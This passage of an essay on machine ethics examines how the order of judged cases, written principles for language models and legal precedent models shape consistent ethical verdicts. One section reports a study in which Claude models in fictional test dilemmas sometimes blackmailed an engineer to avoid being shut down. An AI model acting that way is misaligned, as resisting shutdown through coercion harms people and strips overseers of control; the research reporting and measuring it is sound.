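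The choice of cases also had some effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the trapdoor version, 32% said it was better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

Order can also affect judgments about the cases philosophers use to test the doctrine. In the Loop case, as Schwitzgebel (2013) describes it, the side track leads back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. Judith Jarvis Thomson used this case to challenge the doctrine, since the person's death seems to be a means of saving the five, yet diverting the trolley can still seem acceptable. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people were less willing to accept diverting the trolley in Loop when it followed Push than when it followed Switch.

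The philosopher Mike Otsuka wonders whether the debate would have gone differently if philosophers had first considered a looping case alongside Push. When Otsuka taught the cases in that order, most students who gave an opinion rejected diverting the trolley. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

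There is better evidence that a single case can change a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone says no. The researchers then asked participants how strongly they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Agreement was 0.79 standard deviations lower than in a control group that had not seen the transplant case, and still 0.59 lower about six hours later. In a second experiment, agreement was also lower among people who were asked about the principle only after the delay, so the change didn't depend on asking them straight away.

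Only about a third of the participants came back for the second session, although their initial answers did not differ reliably from those of the people who didn't. Some participants may have realised for the first time that "whatever means necessary" includes killing an innocent person, and so understood the principle better rather than changed their minds about it. The experiment also shows the effect of seeing a counterexample, not of seeing the same cases in a different order.

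The order of dilemmas could change a program's principle even if it never changed the ethicists' own principles. Suppose the only duties are saving lives and not killing, and that intervening has differentials of (2, −2) in both Switch and Push. An ethicist who starts with Switch might accept diverting the boxcar and then reject pushing. The positive cases would be (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which add up to (0, 0), so no list of clauses could fit them. GenEth would prompt the ethicist for a further distinction, who might add a duty not to use people as a means, something like the doctrine of double effect. If the same ethicist started with Push and rejected both actions, the two positive cases would be identical and the program would need no new duty.

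### Consistency, attention and contrast

One explanation is that people want to be consistent with their last answer. This fits another part of the 2015 study, which used dilemmas like Tversky and Kahneman's choice between two programmes for a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble. In the first dilemma, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but only 32% did when it was about lives saved. The second dilemma used the opposite wording, and the answers moved closer to 50%, as they would if some people had stuck with their previous choice.

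Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, found a similar effect outside ethics. They reanalysed 320 people's answers to questions about a device with four connected parts, such as whether one part would have worked if another had failed. A model in which people sometimes treat their earlier answers as facts when answering the next question predicted the data better than models without this feature.

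But a wish to be consistent can't explain why people who accept flipping the switch then reject pushing. The first case may instead draw attention to a particular feature. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify forbidding an action than permitting it. Someone who rejects pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply this to the next case, while someone who accepts flipping the switch may not think of any principle. They also discuss the possibility that pushing provokes a strong emotional reaction, which would make opinions about it harder to change.

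A third possible explanation is contrast, in which a case looks better after a worse one. Contrast can't be the main explanation here, because it would make flipping the switch seem more acceptable after Push, and flipping it seems less acceptable. It might matter when the cases are less alike.

These explanations suggest different precautions for a session with ethicists. If the order effect arises because people want to be consistent with their last answer, reminding the ethicists that the program needs consistent verdicts could make it worse. Schwitzgebel raises a similar worry about warning people that order matters. Hiding the ethicists' earlier answers might help a little. If the effect arises because the first case draws attention to a feature, it should appear even when the ethicists read that case without judging it, and scoring every duty before giving a verdict should reduce it.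 If contrast is the cause, an ethicist would be too lenient after an extreme case, so the organiser should avoid putting an extreme case just before a borderline one. An experiment in which some people judge the first case and others only read it would help separate the consistency explanation from the attention explanation.

### Collecting verdicts

The most dependable way to remove the influence of earlier cases is to have each person judge only one case. Wiegmann and colleagues did this to get their baseline, but they needed 100 people to get 20 judgments on each of five cases, and few projects could recruit that many ethicists.

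Randomising the order is easier, but it doesn't cancel an effect that mostly goes in one direction. Across Wiegmann and colleagues' two orders combined, diverting the train had an average rating of 3.38, just below the midpoint of 3.5, with 25 people for and 25 against. Among those who judged it alone, the average was 4.45, and 17 out of 20 were in favour. A panel that randomised between these two orders could therefore be deadlocked on a case that most people accept when they judge it alone.

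A panel could randomise the order and count only each member's first verdict. Otsuka notes that Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test reported its results this way. The panel could still use the later verdicts to check whether order mattered, by comparing members who judged a case early with those who judged it late.

Asking ethicists to judge the early cases again is also useful, but people sometimes change their verdicts even when the order stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed. Even so, 10% switched sides on the footbridge dilemma (a version of Push), and 16% and 20% did on two others. So if an ethicist reverses 15% of the early verdicts, the order of the cases may not be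 the cause.

To detect an order effect, the panel would need to have some members judge the cases again in the same order and others in a different order, then see whether the second group changes more verdicts. Rejudging the early cases at the end of the same session is less informative because members have just seen all the later ones. If a verdict depends on the order, the panel should discuss the case before adding it to the case base, since every later principle must agree with the panel's decision.

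## Testing written principles for language models against past cases

Ethicists can also write a principle in plain English and have a language model apply it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents of this kind. The coverage constraint still requires a new wording to give the right verdict in every stored case. Anyone can determine whether a list of lower bounds covers a case by comparing numbers, but a sentence like "accept a refusal if the patient understands what is at stake" gives a verdict only once someone interprets it.

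Testing written principles against past cases tests both the principles and the reader who applies them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of answers using lists of written principles. A model either read the whole list and decided, or applied each principle separately and went with the majority. With the same principles, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

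### The test loop

The basic procedure is to keep a collection of judged cases, reword the principle, run the model on every case, and review the changed verdicts before accepting or rejecting the new wording. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that comes close to this. In their example, a bank's chatbot is meant to answer only finance questions. It refuses to discuss managing a credit score during a job search because it classifies this as an employment question. The user marks the refusal as a mistake and explains why. The tool generates three similar questions to test the explanation, suggests a new line for the instructions, and reruns every stored case. It then shows the old and new answers side by side.

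Sixteen people wrote moderation policies with the tool and with a simpler version of it, taking up to ten minutes for each. They collected an average of 14 test cases with the full tool and 8 with the simpler version. The policies they wrote with the full tool also matched their own judgments of 20 new comments more closely, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.56 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

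The tool summarises each version by its overall accuracy. If the old wording gets 10 of 14 cases right, and the new one fixes three and breaks one, accuracy rises from 71% to 86%, but the new wording still violates the coverage constraint. Users can see the broken case in the table, but they don't have to fix it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a stricter routine in which developers keep a fixed set of important cases and earlier failures, rerun it whenever the model or the instructions change, and look for new errors. None of the studies discussed here reports revising a text under a rule that the new version must preserve every past verdict.

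A changed verdict also doesn't show whether the wording or the old verdict is wrong. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) have groups discuss and vote on concrete cases, which helps the groups tell a disagreement about wording from a disagreement about the case. *PolicyPad* (2025) lets groups draft a policy together and use existing scenarios to test a model that follows it.

### Verdicts as frequencies

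A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its verdict on a case is best described by how often it gives each answer. Suppose that, with a given wording of the principles, a model gives the right verdict 99% of the time on each of 200 stored cases, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 200 right in one run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A strict coverage constraint would therefore reject that wording about seven times out of eight. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the model would need to be right about 99.97% of the time on each case.

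A perfect run is less likely if the errors are concentrated in a few cases. If the model is always right in 196 cases and right half the time in the other four, its average reliability is still 99%, but the chance of a perfect run is 1 in 16.

Randomness also makes it hard to interpret changed verdicts. Suppose a model is 99% reliable and the rewording has no effect on it. If someone runs the bank once with the old wording and once with the new, each verdict still has a 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 chance of changing, or about 2%, so about four of the 200 will change by chance.

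Real models can be less steady than this. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Verdicts still changed between identical runs 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model. In a bank of 200 cases, between one and 14 verdicts would change.

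Running each case three times and taking the majority verdict would help a lot. A model that is 99% reliable on each run would then have a 94% chance of judging every case in the bank correctly. Each run should be a fresh conversation, since earlier cases might influence a model's later answers, as they do with people.

Majority voting doesn't help when the model's answers to a case split about evenly, but repeated runs reveal these cases so that the ethicists can clarify the wording. To be 95% confident that the error rate in a single case is below 1%, one would need 299 runs without a mistake, or almost 60,000 for the whole bank. It makes sense to reserve this much testing for cases in which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

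### New models and harmless edits

GenEth's answers can change even when no verdict requires it, but only when the program learns a new principle. A language model's answers under a written principle can change when someone replaces the model, even if the text of the principle stays the same.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the items.

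Much of this disagreement occurs even when the model stays the same. Clifford and colleagues found that two models applying the same principle to the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, compared with a baseline of only 81% within one model.

Edits that preserve the meaning can change verdicts too. Weng and colleagues edited a safety policy in ways that three annotators agreed left its meaning intact. Moving the exceptions into a section at the beginning was the most disruptive edit for most of the models. For one model, it changed 9.1% more verdicts than running the original policy again. The largest model they tested, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such increase, so this may become less of a problem as models improve.

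The models did respond to the policy's meaning. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and 515 of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

Developers can reorder a list of clauses without rechecking any cases, but they must retest a principle written as text on all the past cases even after just tidying the wording. Passing the test also shows only that the text works with the model tested. Developers could reword the principle for each new model until the model reproduces the earlier verdicts, but after a few rounds the text might reflect the models' quirks more than anyone's ethics.

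### Wording that fits everything

A model that already agrees with the ethicists about the four MedEthEx patients would pass all four cases with the principle "do what a wise and compassionate doctor would do", or with almost any other wording. An easy way to detect this is to run the bank of past cases with no principle. If the model gets a case right without the principle, that case is little evidence for the wording.

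Clifford and colleagues found this problem in principles that models had written to explain people's choices. Many were so narrow that they almost never applied, while the broader ones tended to be vague and left the decision to the model.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's vagueness by how much readers disagree when they apply it. Suppose a school bans students from using AI for homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself on the course material. If a proportion x of readers think the policy allows this, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The policy's score is the average over many cases. Asking a model to rate the text directly didn't work, because some policies sound decisive but still divide readers.

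Ethicists could have several language models apply the same written principle to cases that nobody has judged, and treat the cases on which the models disagree as unsettled. This is a rough way to separate the cases the principle decides from those it leaves open. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the models may share an assumption that isn't in the text.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, went further and revised rules to reduce disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations.

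The researchers then revised five rules that were especially open to interpretation. They prompted one model to read each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as narrowly or broadly. Another model proposed rewordings based on conversations where these readings led to different results, and the researchers kept the rewordings that produced the least disagreement. On 5,000 new conversations, average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10, on a scale where 1 is an even split.

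One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision forbids them to "promote or condone" these things. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the new one. The new rule is also weaker, since a neutral description of torture might violate the original but satisfy the revision.

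He and colleagues checked for changes in meaning by asking seven people to compare the versions, and most saw no substantial change in the revisions they selected. But they didn't test the new rules against past verdicts. A single stored verdict about a neutral description of torture might have revealed the difference.

Developers make much larger revisions than this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026 with one meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. It is unclear whether any developer requires a new version to reproduce the verdicts people endorsed under the old one.

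### Past decisions as precedents

Another option is to show the model past cases directly. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, the public and language models assemble collections of judged cases to complement written constitutions. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a procedure in which a person or a model finds similar past cases, selects precedents from them and then decides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that such methods are appealing because people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle.

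*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how precedents affect a model that also has written rules. It used 65 borderline requests under nine policies, such as the refund rules of the game store Steam. In one request, a customer wants a refund after playing a game for three hours, but the policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play.

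The researchers gave the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each request alongside three near-copies. The near-copies had facts that favoured approval in some runs, such as less playing time, and facts that favoured denial in others. The researchers also switched the recorded decisions, so some contradicted the rules.

If we treat the near-copies as stronger and weaker versions of the request, which is only roughly right, we can compare the model with Horty's a fortiori model of precedent:

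| Near-copies | Recorded decision | Answer under the a fortiori model | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Denied | Deny | 6% |
| Weaker | Approved | Approve | 74% |
| Stronger | Approved | Free | 44% |
| Weaker | Denied | Free | 29% |
| None | | | 55% |

The model usually gave the answer that the precedents forced, even though the precedents that forced an answer had been decided wrongly. But it also changed its answers when the precedents forced neither answer. Correct approvals of stronger requests reduced the approval rate for the borderline request from 55% to 44%, although approving a customer who played for one hour is no reason to refuse one who played for three. The borderline request may look worse next to stronger ones.

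Precedents also seem to have much more influence when they closely resemble the request. Switching the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 43 points when the precedents were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of another request under the same policy.

A mistaken verdict can therefore spread to similar cases. In another experiment, the researchers reversed a quarter of the stored decisions. The model's answers moved about 18 points towards the errors when the reversals were random, and 40 points when they affected the cases it was most likely to see. Having a model decide each precedent again before using it reduced the shift to 10 points or less. That check makes sense for a refund desk with clerical errors, but in an ethical case base it would let the model overrule the ethicists.

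*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moderates posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu without using written rules when it decides. It finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000, and each one that is similar enough gets a vote. If the post being judged is already in the library, it gets only one vote on its own case, so the other posts can outvote it.

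When the policy changes, moderators relabel the stored cases instead of retraining the model. In the researchers' test set of 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, 10,000 got a new label after a policy change. The coverage constraint would forbid these new labels, but a platform that has changed its policy wants different verdicts. Before rejecting a wording because it changes a verdict, someone should check that the old verdict still applies.

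### What a good fit is evidence for

A wording that passes the whole bank may still fail in new kinds of cases. There is relevant evidence from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic that changed the model's training instead of a written principle. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

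| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

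A token is a word or part of a word. The assistant always resisted the temptation in the second and third rows, so the reasons it gave probably explain the large difference.

Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, even though its training resembled the tests much less. Similarly, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

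The audits don't isolate the effect of reasons, so they don't establish that reasons generalise while verdicts don't. The advice data also involved different situations, in which the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. But different situations weren't enough by themselves, since the misbehaviour rate in the original tests was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

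The same caution applies to a written principle that someone has reworded until it passes the bank. Nine of the 16 people who used Lee and Kahng's full tool put concrete examples in their instructions, compared with two of those who used the simpler version. Examples can make a policy clearer, but instructions that include the whole bank could pass it without helping with any other case, much like a formal principle that just lists the judged cases.

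Ethicists should therefore withhold some verdicts from whoever writes the principle. These should cover different kinds of dilemmas, not just near-copies of the cases in the bank. For the refusal principle, they might hold back cases about a patient who demands a useless treatment or a family that wants to hide a diagnosis. If they reword the principle after seeing the results, they need new cases for the next test. They can add the old cases to the bank and use them to check whether later wordings contradict those verdicts.

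## Whether early verdicts become fixed

Every later principle has to agree with the verdicts already in the case base, so an early mistake could determine the verdicts in many later cases and become hard to undo. Researchers often call this lock-in. MedEthEx, which was trained on four verdicts, shows how much lock-in a few cases can cause.

### How much four verdicts settle

Because of the verdict on the religious refusal, (−4, −4, 3), every fitting principle must cover all triples that are at least as high on all three duties. In those triples, nonmaleficence and beneficence can each take any of nine values, and autonomy can be 3 or 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 triples. No fitting principle can cover the 162 reversals of these triples, so this one verdict forces 324 of the 729 possible triples.

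The virus case, (0, −2, 2), forces 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 triples to be covered. The religious refusal had already forced 70 of these, so the virus case adds 35, plus their 35 reversals. The other two verdicts work the same way:

| Verdict added | Forced triples (of 729) | Forced cases in the refusal dilemma (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | 324 | 9 |
| Virus | 394 | 11 |
| Cancer | 466 | 15 |
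| Facial growth | 482 | 16 |

This leaves 247 of the 729 triples free, about a third. But most of the 729 can't occur in this dilemma. For example, the autonomy scores never tie because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, the choice always involves the patient's autonomy but never goes as far as forcing treatment. Only 36 triples are possible, two for each of the 18 cases. The last column is therefore the better measure, and it shows more lock-in, with four verdicts settling 89% of the cases a doctor could meet, compared with 66% of all triples.

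The table also overstates the first verdict's effect. If the same verdicts arrived in the opposite order, the totals would be 70, 154, 298 and 482. The religious refusal adds 324 triples if it comes first and 184 if it comes last, but the final total is the same, as it must be when the verdicts are fixed.

How extreme the case is matters more. A verdict to accept a fully autonomous refusal with nothing at stake, (0, 0, 3), would have forced only 100 triples on its own. The religious refusal forces more than three times as many because it puts autonomy above the highest possible medical stakes. Extreme cases teach a program efficiently, but a mistake about one can do much more damage.

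### Law as a shrinking set of rules

Courts face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Binding Force of Law*, a draft paper by Sigstad and Spamann, models the law as a version space, the set of all rules that agree with past decisions. Each rule assigns weights to the facts of a case, and the plaintiff wins if the total reaches a threshold.

If the rules in this set give different verdicts on a case, the judge can decide either way without appearing to break the law, and in the model the judge follows personal ideology. If the rules all give the same verdict, the judge follows it, because the disapproval of other judges would outweigh the benefit of the preferred outcome. Judges can therefore be constrained by law and still disagree along ideological lines. Unless someone overrules a decision, the share of cases left open can only stay the same or fall.

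A judge in the model can overrule past decisions, with a fixed penalty C for each one removed. Let α be the value of the judge's preferred outcome, and W the smallest number of decisions the judge would have to remove to reach it. The judge overrules only if α is greater than C × W. For any given case and outcome, new decisions can raise W but never lower it.

Suppose a judge values getting the preferred outcome 3.5 times as much as they dislike removing one decision. The judge would then overrule three decisions but not four. All the judges in the model value their preferred outcomes equally, so once four decisions stand in the way, no judge will ever overrule them.

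W can rise even when judges are only following precedent. Suppose a patient's refusal is fully autonomous and risks severe harm but only some lost benefit, (−4, −2, 3). The verdict on the religious refusal requires the panel to accept this one too. If the panel sees ten such patients and stores all ten verdicts, changing its answer for patients like these will mean withdrawing eleven verdicts instead of one. The ten forced verdicts add no evidence, but they make the original harder to remove. The panel could avoid this by recording each forced verdict as a consequence of the original, so that withdrawing the original also withdraws the verdicts it forced.

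Sigstad and Spamann also argue that the law depends on the order in which cases arrive. In their example, a single number describes each case. Judge A leans towards plaintiffs and Judge B towards defendants:

| | Case 0.5, heard first | Case 0.8, heard second | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | Judge A, for the plaintiff | Judge B, for the defendant | Higher numbers favour the defendant |
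| Second arrangement | Judge B, for the defendant | Judge A, for the plaintiff | Higher numbers favour the plaintiff |

The cases come in the same order in both rows, but the judges are swapped, and the surviving rules are almost completely different. If each judge kept the same case and the cases came in the opposite order, the same rules would survive. The example therefore shows that the law depends on who hears which case. The order would matter here only if the judges sat in a fixed rotation, so that moving a case also changed its judge.

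Order can matter in this model for a different reason. Suppose Judge A hears cases 0.2 and 0.8, and Judge B hears case 0.5. No single threshold can separate 0.5 from both 0.2 and 0.8, so whoever judges the last case has to rule against their own inclination. (This ignores a rule with zero weight and a zero threshold, which treats every case as a tie.) List's theorem predicts this dependence on order whenever the inclinations conflict.

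Both kinds of dependence could affect a panel that divides its cases among members. If several ethicists judged each early case, the result would depend less on who happened to get it.

### When a court stops hearing cases

Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, show that the law can become fixed even when all the judges want the same thing. In their model, courts don't know which facts call for which outcome. A high court can hear one case at a time and learns the right answer to each case it hears, but each hearing uses resources. Lower courts then estimate the answers to other cases from the nearest precedents.

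The running example is police searches, which courts can roughly arrange in order of intrusiveness. Suppose a search at position 2 turns out to be acceptable by a margin of 3, and one at position 6 unacceptable by a margin of 1. Lower courts draw a straight line between the two results, which crosses zero at position 5. They allow searches between 2 and 5 and exclude evidence from those between 5 and 6.

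The high court chooses each case based on what it learned from earlier ones, so the law's development depends on its history. Eventually the remaining errors don't justify another hearing. The court then learns nothing new, so it has no reason to hear a case in the next period either. Callander and Clark prove that the court stops hearing cases in finite time with probability one.

The precedents are never wrong in this model, so the high court has no reason to reverse them. But the lower courts' guesses about cases the high court never heard become fixed. MedEthEx has the same problem. Its training stopped after four verdicts, so its answers in the two free cases of the refusal dilemma are still guesses. One or two more verdicts would have settled both cases.

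Callander and Clark's precedents strictly settle only cases with identical facts. When a case falls between two similar precedents, a surprising decision can create an exception, such as one unacceptable kind of search between two acceptable kinds. Lists of lower bounds don't allow such exceptions, so a single MedEthEx verdict can force 324 triples. Anyone who wants early verdicts to fix fewer later ones could start by checking, for each duty, whether doing better on it can ever count against an action.

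### Distinguishing a case or redescribing it

The least disruptive way to avoid an unwelcome precedent is to distinguish the new case from the old one, which leaves the old verdict in place. With lists of lower bounds, this is possible only in free cases, where the side that won before is now weaker on at least one duty.

Distinguishing cases doesn't help a later patient who is just like the earlier one. If the verdict on the religious refusal was wrong, the program will keep giving wrong advice about such patients, however carefully the panel distinguishes other patients from them.

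It can also weaken precedent more than anyone intended. Sigstad and Spamann note that when a case has many features, a judge has many ways to argue that the earlier decision depended on something absent from the new case. If other judges tolerate small departures, these become precedents too, and the law can reach outcomes that earlier decisions had ruled out. The conditions that Raz and Simpson placed on narrowing a rule limit this only if courts enforce them.

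GenEth can resolve such a conflict differently, by adding duties. In its first driving case, the system should leave the driver in control, with differentials of (0, 0, 2) for collision, lane and autonomy. On those three duties alone, the verdict to take control from a reckless speeder is (0, 0, −2), the exact reverse, so no principle could fit both. Adding duties for speed and harm changes the two cases to (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), which removes the conflict.

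Adding a duty limits what every earlier verdict requires in other cases, not just the verdict that caused trouble. Earlier cases score 0 on the new duty by default, so they no longer determine the verdict in a case where that duty favours the other side. For example, the first verdict no longer requires leaving the speeder in control, because that action's scores, (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), are not at least as high as (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) on every duty.

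MedEthEx shows how large this effect can be. Anderson and colleagues planned to add a fourth duty, justice. If justice had the same nine possible differentials as the other duties and all four training cases scored 0 on it, the share of combinations with a forced answer would fall from 66% to 37% (2,410 of 6,561). Cases where the two actions tie on justice would keep the same forced answers as before.

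This is reasonable if the new duty matters and was absent from the earlier cases. But the default of 0 could be wrong. If the religious patient's infection could have spread to other people, a duty to protect them would have favoured treatment all along. The ethicists should therefore score all the old cases on a new duty before using it to resolve a conflict.

Callander and Clark give a legal example of new circumstances reopening an old question. A colonial ordinance of 1647 allowed private ownership of beaches in what is now Maine, and courts more or less settled the question in the nineteenth century. It returned to court in the 1980s, after people had begun to commonly use beaches for leisure. The courts still sided with the owners, so considering a new feature doesn't have to change the outcome.

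Widening a scale works similarly. Suppose ethicists decide that certain, immediate death deserves a harm score of 3 instead of 2. A fully autonomous refusal that would cause such a death is then represented as (−6, −4, 3). The verdict on the religious refusal no longer determines the verdict on this case, so the ethicists could recommend trying again without contradicting the earlier verdict. Anderson and Anderson intend both methods for contradictions between correct verdicts. If one verdict was a mistake, adding detail preserves the mistake and makes the principle more complicated.

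Both methods also weaken precedent's protection against special pleading, since an ethicist can use them to escape an unwelcome answer.

### Overruling a verdict

Overruling a verdict means openly admitting that it was a mistake. GenEth lets users edit and delete cases, so withdrawing a verdict takes little effort. The program can then learn a new principle from the cases that remain.

In the refusal dilemma, 12 of the 16 forced cases depend on a single verdict and the other four depend on two. Suppose the ethicists reverse their verdict on the religious refusal and decide that the doctor should try again. The new verdict is compatible with the other three verdicts, so none of them has to change. Among the nine possible fully autonomous refusals, the new verdict settles one, the virus case settles two, and the other six become free.

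When the ethicists withdraw an extreme verdict, they also lose the answers it supported in milder cases. They may never have doubted some of these answers, such as accepting a fully autonomous refusal that risks only some harm, but the program would replace them with new guesses. Before withdrawing the verdict, the ethicists should review those milder cases and record separate verdicts for the answers they still accept.

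Courts sometimes overrule when they could have reached the same result without doing so. Sigstad and Spamann illustrate their model with four decisions of the US Supreme Court on whether the government may treat people differently by race. They score each case on how prominently race featured and how strong the government's interest was:

| Case | Prominence of race | Government interest | Outcome |
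|---|---|---|---|
| Brown (school segregation) | 1.0 | 0.1 | Struck down |
| Korematsu (wartime internment) | 0.8 | 0.95 | Upheld |
| Grutter (university admissions, 2003) | 0.3 | 0.85 | Upheld |
| SFFA (university admissions, 2023) | 0.7 | 0.65 | Struck down |

They describe SFFA as overruling Grutter, with a gain to the majority that exceeded the penalty for overruling. But no overruling was necessary on their own numbers, because a rule that strikes down a policy whenever the first score is at least as high as the second fits all four decisions. The judges in the model would have distinguished Grutter and avoided the penalty.

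One explanation is that two numbers can't adequately describe these cases. Another is that courts overrule partly to change the answers in future cases, whereas each judge in the model cares only about the present one. Changing future answers matters to ethicists too. A panel might be able to work around a bad verdict case by case, but it would have to keep doing so, and the program would still apply the verdict wherever nobody had intervened.

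If verdicts can be overruled, no past verdict is guaranteed to remain in force. Marking an overruled verdict as withdrawn, with a date and a reason, is better than deleting it, because users can then see that the advice has changed and why.

### Verdicts that can be outweighed

A program could also treat past verdicts as evidence of varying strength. It would give each verdict a weight, add up the weights of the verdicts each principle contradicts, and choose the principle with the lowest total. In his account of precedent, Horty uses similar soft constraints, which are persuasive but not absolute, to explain how a court can overrule.

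Suppose ethicists later judge that a doctor should try again in three fully autonomous refusals with somewhat less at stake, (2, 2, −3), (2, 4, −3) and (4, 2, −3). Each of these verdicts conflicts with the earlier one on the religious refusal. If all four verdicts have a weight of 1, the program drops the old one and keeps the three new ones, and must then recommend trying again with the religious patient too. If the old verdict has a weight of 5 because five ethicists agreed on it, the program keeps it and drops the other three.

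Any verdict can be overturned under this scheme. Someone has to choose the weights, and three verdicts may not be three independent pieces of evidence, because the same earlier case could have influenced everyone on the afternoon they were reached. Forced verdicts should have no weight of their own, or the program would count the original verdict again each time the panel followed it.

*Thinking and Open Ideas*, a set of informal notes for Sigstad and Spamann's project, suggests that a precedent's influence might fade as the facts become less similar, so that it binds only similar cases. This would limit how far a mistake could spread, but it works badly for duties. A fully autonomous refusal with nothing at stake differs greatly from the religious refusal, yet it is an even clearer case for accepting the patient's decision. The precedent would have less influence on this case, even though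 the argument from it is stronger here.

Richard Re's *Precedent as Permission* (2021) argues that precedent can be useful without binding anyone. It gives judges a shortcut to a fairly good answer and shields them from political pressure to decide differently. A doctor could similarly treat a case base as a respectable default that needs no further defence. But if the doctor is free to ignore it, two similar patients may be treated differently.

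The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that an interpretation of the law must fit past decisions well enough, but need not fit them perfectly. Among the interpretations that meet this threshold, a judge should choose the one that makes the law morally best. The judge may then treat some of the decisions that don't fit it as mistakes.

If a principle has to fit only three of the four MedEthEx verdicts, weighted sums become possible again. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy fit every verdict except the one on the religious refusal, where they would require a doctor to press a dying man to abandon his objection. Weights of 4, 10 and 19 fit every verdict except the one on the cancer patient. They would let him refuse chemotherapy in the mistaken belief that he has no cancer.

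A threshold doesn't determine which of these is the mistake. Dworkin leaves that to the judge's moral reasoning, but a program would need its own way to choose, and a preference for simple principles would discard whichever verdict complicated them. This approach gives up the protection for exceptional cases, which are often the reason for collecting verdicts. If a program uses a threshold, it should show the ethicists every verdict it proposes to reject and let them decide.

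### Reasons to keep past verdicts

One reason to respect a past verdict is equal treatment. If a hospital accepted one patient's refusal last month, a similar patient can reasonably expect the same this month. This is a good argument against changing the answer for one person, but a weaker one against changing it for everyone from now on, since if the first patient was treated wrongly, treating a second the same way doesn't help the first.

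People also rely on earlier answers. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that precedent lets people predict the legal consequences of their actions and restrains decision makers who have unusual preferences. A patient who filled in a form about future treatment because of a hospital's known policy may be worse off if the policy changes. Nobody has relied on a verdict that ethicists gave last week about an invented patient, so this argument for keeping earlier verdicts gets stronger only as people start using the advice.

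The best argument for keeping principles consistent with past verdicts, at least for institutions, is that it makes it harder to revise a principle for convenience. Suppose a hospital is short of staff and would save time by no longer trying to persuade depressed patients to accept treatment. That change would contradict the verdict on the patient with the facial growth. The ethicists gave that verdict before anyone had an interest in the answer, which is a reason to trust it more than a new opinion that would save the hospital time.

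This argument supports making revision difficult and public, but not impossible. Allowing only a separate panel to withdraw verdicts, and requiring it to give its reasons, would provide most of the same protection.

### Reasons to distrust them

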